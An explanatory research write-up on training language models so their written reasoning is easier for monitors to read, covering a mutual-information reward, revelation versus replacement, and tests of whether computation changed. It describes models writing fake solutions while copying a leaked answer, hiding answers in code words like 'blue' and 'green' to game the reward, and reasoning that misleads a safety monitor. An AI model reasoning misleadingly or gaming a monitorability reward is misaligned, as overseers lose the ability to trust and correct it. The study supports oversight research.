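The reasoning changed much more than the behaviour. One model on the word-limit task accounts for most of the fall from 87% to 79%. In the other eight combinations of model and task, the average fell only from 85% to about 84%. The openness also led the monitor to raise more false alarms about models trained on the intended reward, especially when those models had to judge other models' answers.

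### Rewarding text that predicts the output

*astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, predicts that monitoring written reasoning will get harder over time however hard developers try. Anwar and colleagues are more hopeful and think developers should train for monitorability directly. Their method rewards reasoning that makes the output easier to predict, whatever the output is, so it doesn't require a list of behaviours to look for.

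The quantity they maximise is the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, given the prompt:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

X is the prompt, Z is the written reasoning, O is the output, and H measures uncertainty. The first term is how uncertain someone is about the output after seeing only the prompt. The second is how uncertain they still are after also reading the reasoning, so the difference is how much the reasoning reveals about the output.

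To estimate this, the model answers each prompt several times. The program then calculates how likely each output would be after each of the sampled texts:

reward = [log P(output after its own text) − log (average P(output after each text))] / output length

Suppose the model writes two texts for a yes-or-no question and answers "yes" after the first. If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 after the first text and 0.1 after the second, the average is 0.5 and the reward for this one-token answer is ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59. If "yes" has a probability of 0.5 after both texts, the reward is ln 1 = 0, because reading the text doesn't help predict the answer. Training concentrates on the least informative three-quarters of the texts, so the model can't raise its score just by making its clearest reasoning clearer.

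Mutual information doesn't depend on what the words mean. A model could earn a high reward by writing "blue" before every "yes" and "green" before every "no", which would tell a reader nothing until they had worked out the code. Training discourages this by limiting how far the model's outputs after a given text can drift from the original model's. If the original model followed "blue" with "yes" half the time, training it to always do so uses up some of the permitted drift.

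The limit covers only one of the two factors that determine the model's behaviour:

P(output | prompt) = sum over texts of P(text | prompt) × P(output | prompt, text)

Only the second factor has to stay close to the original. Training can change the first freely, so it can change the model's overall behaviour a great deal by making the model write different texts.

### Revealing a strategy or replacing it

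This freedom lets the reasoning become more informative in two ways, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation and replacement. In revelation, the model keeps its strategy and describes it openly. In replacement, the model switches to another strategy, which changes its reasoning and often its output.

Suppose a prompt accidentally includes the answer to a math problem. The model usually writes what looks like a solution and then copies the given answer. The invented percentages below show how often each combination occurs.

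| What the text describes | Where the answer comes from | Before | After revelation | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | Copying | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Copying | Copying | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Solving the problem | Solving the problem | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Information about the source of the answer | | 0.02 bits | 0.27 bits | 0.27 bits |

Revelation and replacement raise the mutual information by the same amount, so training on the objective doesn't favor either one. Revelation leaves the rate of copying at 90%, while replacement cuts it to 20%. A better monitorability score alone is therefore not enough to tell which change occurred.

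The starting model influences which route training takes. If the model sometimes solves such problems properly, training can make the texts of those solutions more common. If it never does, training has no such texts to build on, and revelation may be easier. Replacement can also satisfy the limit, because the text of a real solution may have led to a real answer even before training. The limit applies to each text separately, whereas each row of the table groups many different texts.

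### Results on compressed and ordinary models

Anwar and colleagues first tested the method on a model whose reasoning had become too brief. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on difficult science questions with a penalty for long responses. An AI judge then rated its reasoning for clarity and coverage, the two properties that Emmons and colleagues separate, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 4. The table shows results on science questions that weren't used in training. The researchers used two limits on how much the outputs could change, and these results are for the looser one.

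| Model | Median length of reasoning (tokens) | Monitorability (0–4) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 881 | 3.79 | 50.4 |
| Original, trained for monitorability | 1,269 | 3.84 | 49.6 |
| Compressed | 261 | 3.48 | 44.3 |
| Compressed, then trained for monitorability | 384 | 3.66 | 46.6 |

Training recovered 56.3% of the monitorability that compression had removed and kept 80.2% of the token savings. Accuracy rose slightly, but the differences are within the margin of error. On competition mathematics, the method recovered 23.6% of the lost monitorability and kept 72.5% of the savings.

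The original model had less room to improve, and its score rose by only 0.05. Its reasoning became 44% longer. Accuracy fell by less than a point on the science questions, rose from 78.6% to 79.0% on a broad knowledge test, and rose from 77.9% to 80.8% on a competition mathematics test with only 60 problems. These results show no clear loss of accuracy, but the extra tokens are a drawback of making the reasoning more legible.

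When the researchers trained the compressed model without the limit on changes to the outputs, accuracy fell to 27.4%, the reasoning grew to an average of 1,931 tokens, and monitorability was lower than with the limit. The objective mattered less than the limit in this experiment, since rewarding the compressed model just for writing more tokens raised monitorability to 3.70, though with longer reasoning. Much of the benefit on the compressed model may therefore come from restoring missing steps.

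In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on harmful requests and had a monitor predict from part of its reasoning whether the answer would be safe. The monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 64% to 75% on one set of requests and by about five points on two others. Longer text doesn't explain the improvement, because the reasoning got shorter, and rewarding length made the predictions worse.

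It is less clear whether the answers came to depend more on the reasoning. Using the step-importance measure from *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Anwar and colleagues found that the share of science solutions with at least one consequential step rose from 37.4% to 41.9% in the compressed model and from 41.9% to 45.5% in the original one. The margins of error overlap in both cases. On the harmful requests, they cut the reasoning short and measured how much this changed the chance of an unsafe answer. The effect didn't grow, and on one set of requests it fell by more than half.

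Training made the written reasoning a better guide to the model's answers, mainly by making it less misleading. Among partial texts that led to safe answers on one set of requests, the share expressing a plan to comply with the harmful request fell from 69% to 24%. The share of unsafe answers on that set also fell, from 26% to 19%, so the model's behaviour changed along with its written reasoning.

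### Evidence that would show a changed computation

Training could change which text a model writes, how it responds to a given text, or the computation inside its layers. Researchers can test for each change separately by comparing the model before and after training.

| Test | Result that would suggest a changed computation |
|---|---|
| Give both models the same text | They give different answers |
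| Stop the models from attending to one step | The step matters to one model and not to the other |
| Read intermediate results from the activations with a probe | One model has results that the other lacks |
| Edit the activations | The same edit has different effects |

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) used all four on three successive versions of Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The first had learned from examples, the second also from preferences between answers, and the third from reinforcement learning as well. The models added numbers of two to six digits, a task chosen because the correct carries are always known.

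When Dalton gave the three versions the same reasoning, they reached similar accuracy, and all three did better with reasoning from the final version than from the earlier ones. Later training therefore seems to have improved the text the model writes, not its ability to use a text. Swapping texts can have side effects, because *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* reports that even a model's own rewrites under a different prompt differ from what it would normally write. In Dalton's test, though, the borrowed text improved accuracy.

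Blocking attention, by contrast, showed that steps that used a carry influenced later predictions more in the second and third versions than in the first. But the second version's reasoning was no more useful to the other versions, so greater dependence on the text didn't by itself make the model more accurate.

The internal tests were less informative. Probes could read the carries about equally well from the first and last versions, but this doesn't establish that the internal calculation stayed the same, because a probe can find information that a model never uses. Dalton then took pairs of problems that differed in one carry and replaced activations from one problem with those from the other. If the model used those activations to represent the carry, one digit of the answer should have changed. In 64 pairs, direct replacement never gave the predicted answer. A method that learned which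 part of the activations to replace succeeded in 1.6% of cases in the first version and 12.5% in the last. The carry may be spread across the network in a form that these edits miss, or the model may add in some other way.

Anwar and colleagues' method deliberately keeps the trained model's response to each text close to the original model's, so swapping texts should reveal little change in how the trained model processes them. Any larger change has to come from how it selects what to write. A probe did predict safe and unsafe answers better from the trained model's activations, with accuracy rising from 71% to 80% on one set of requests. But the trained model had just processed its own, clearer text, so the improvement could come from that text rather than from a change in the model's computation. Giving the original model the same text would help to separate these explanations. If a probe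 did just as well on the original model's activations, the clearer text would be enough to account for the improvement.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares the text and the computation more directly, by tracking how the content of a model's activations develops as the model writes and checking whether the text develops in a similar way. The two developed more similarly when the reasoning was faithful, particularly near the end. Making this comparison before and after training could show whether the text had moved closer to the computation, although similar content would not prove that one caused the other.
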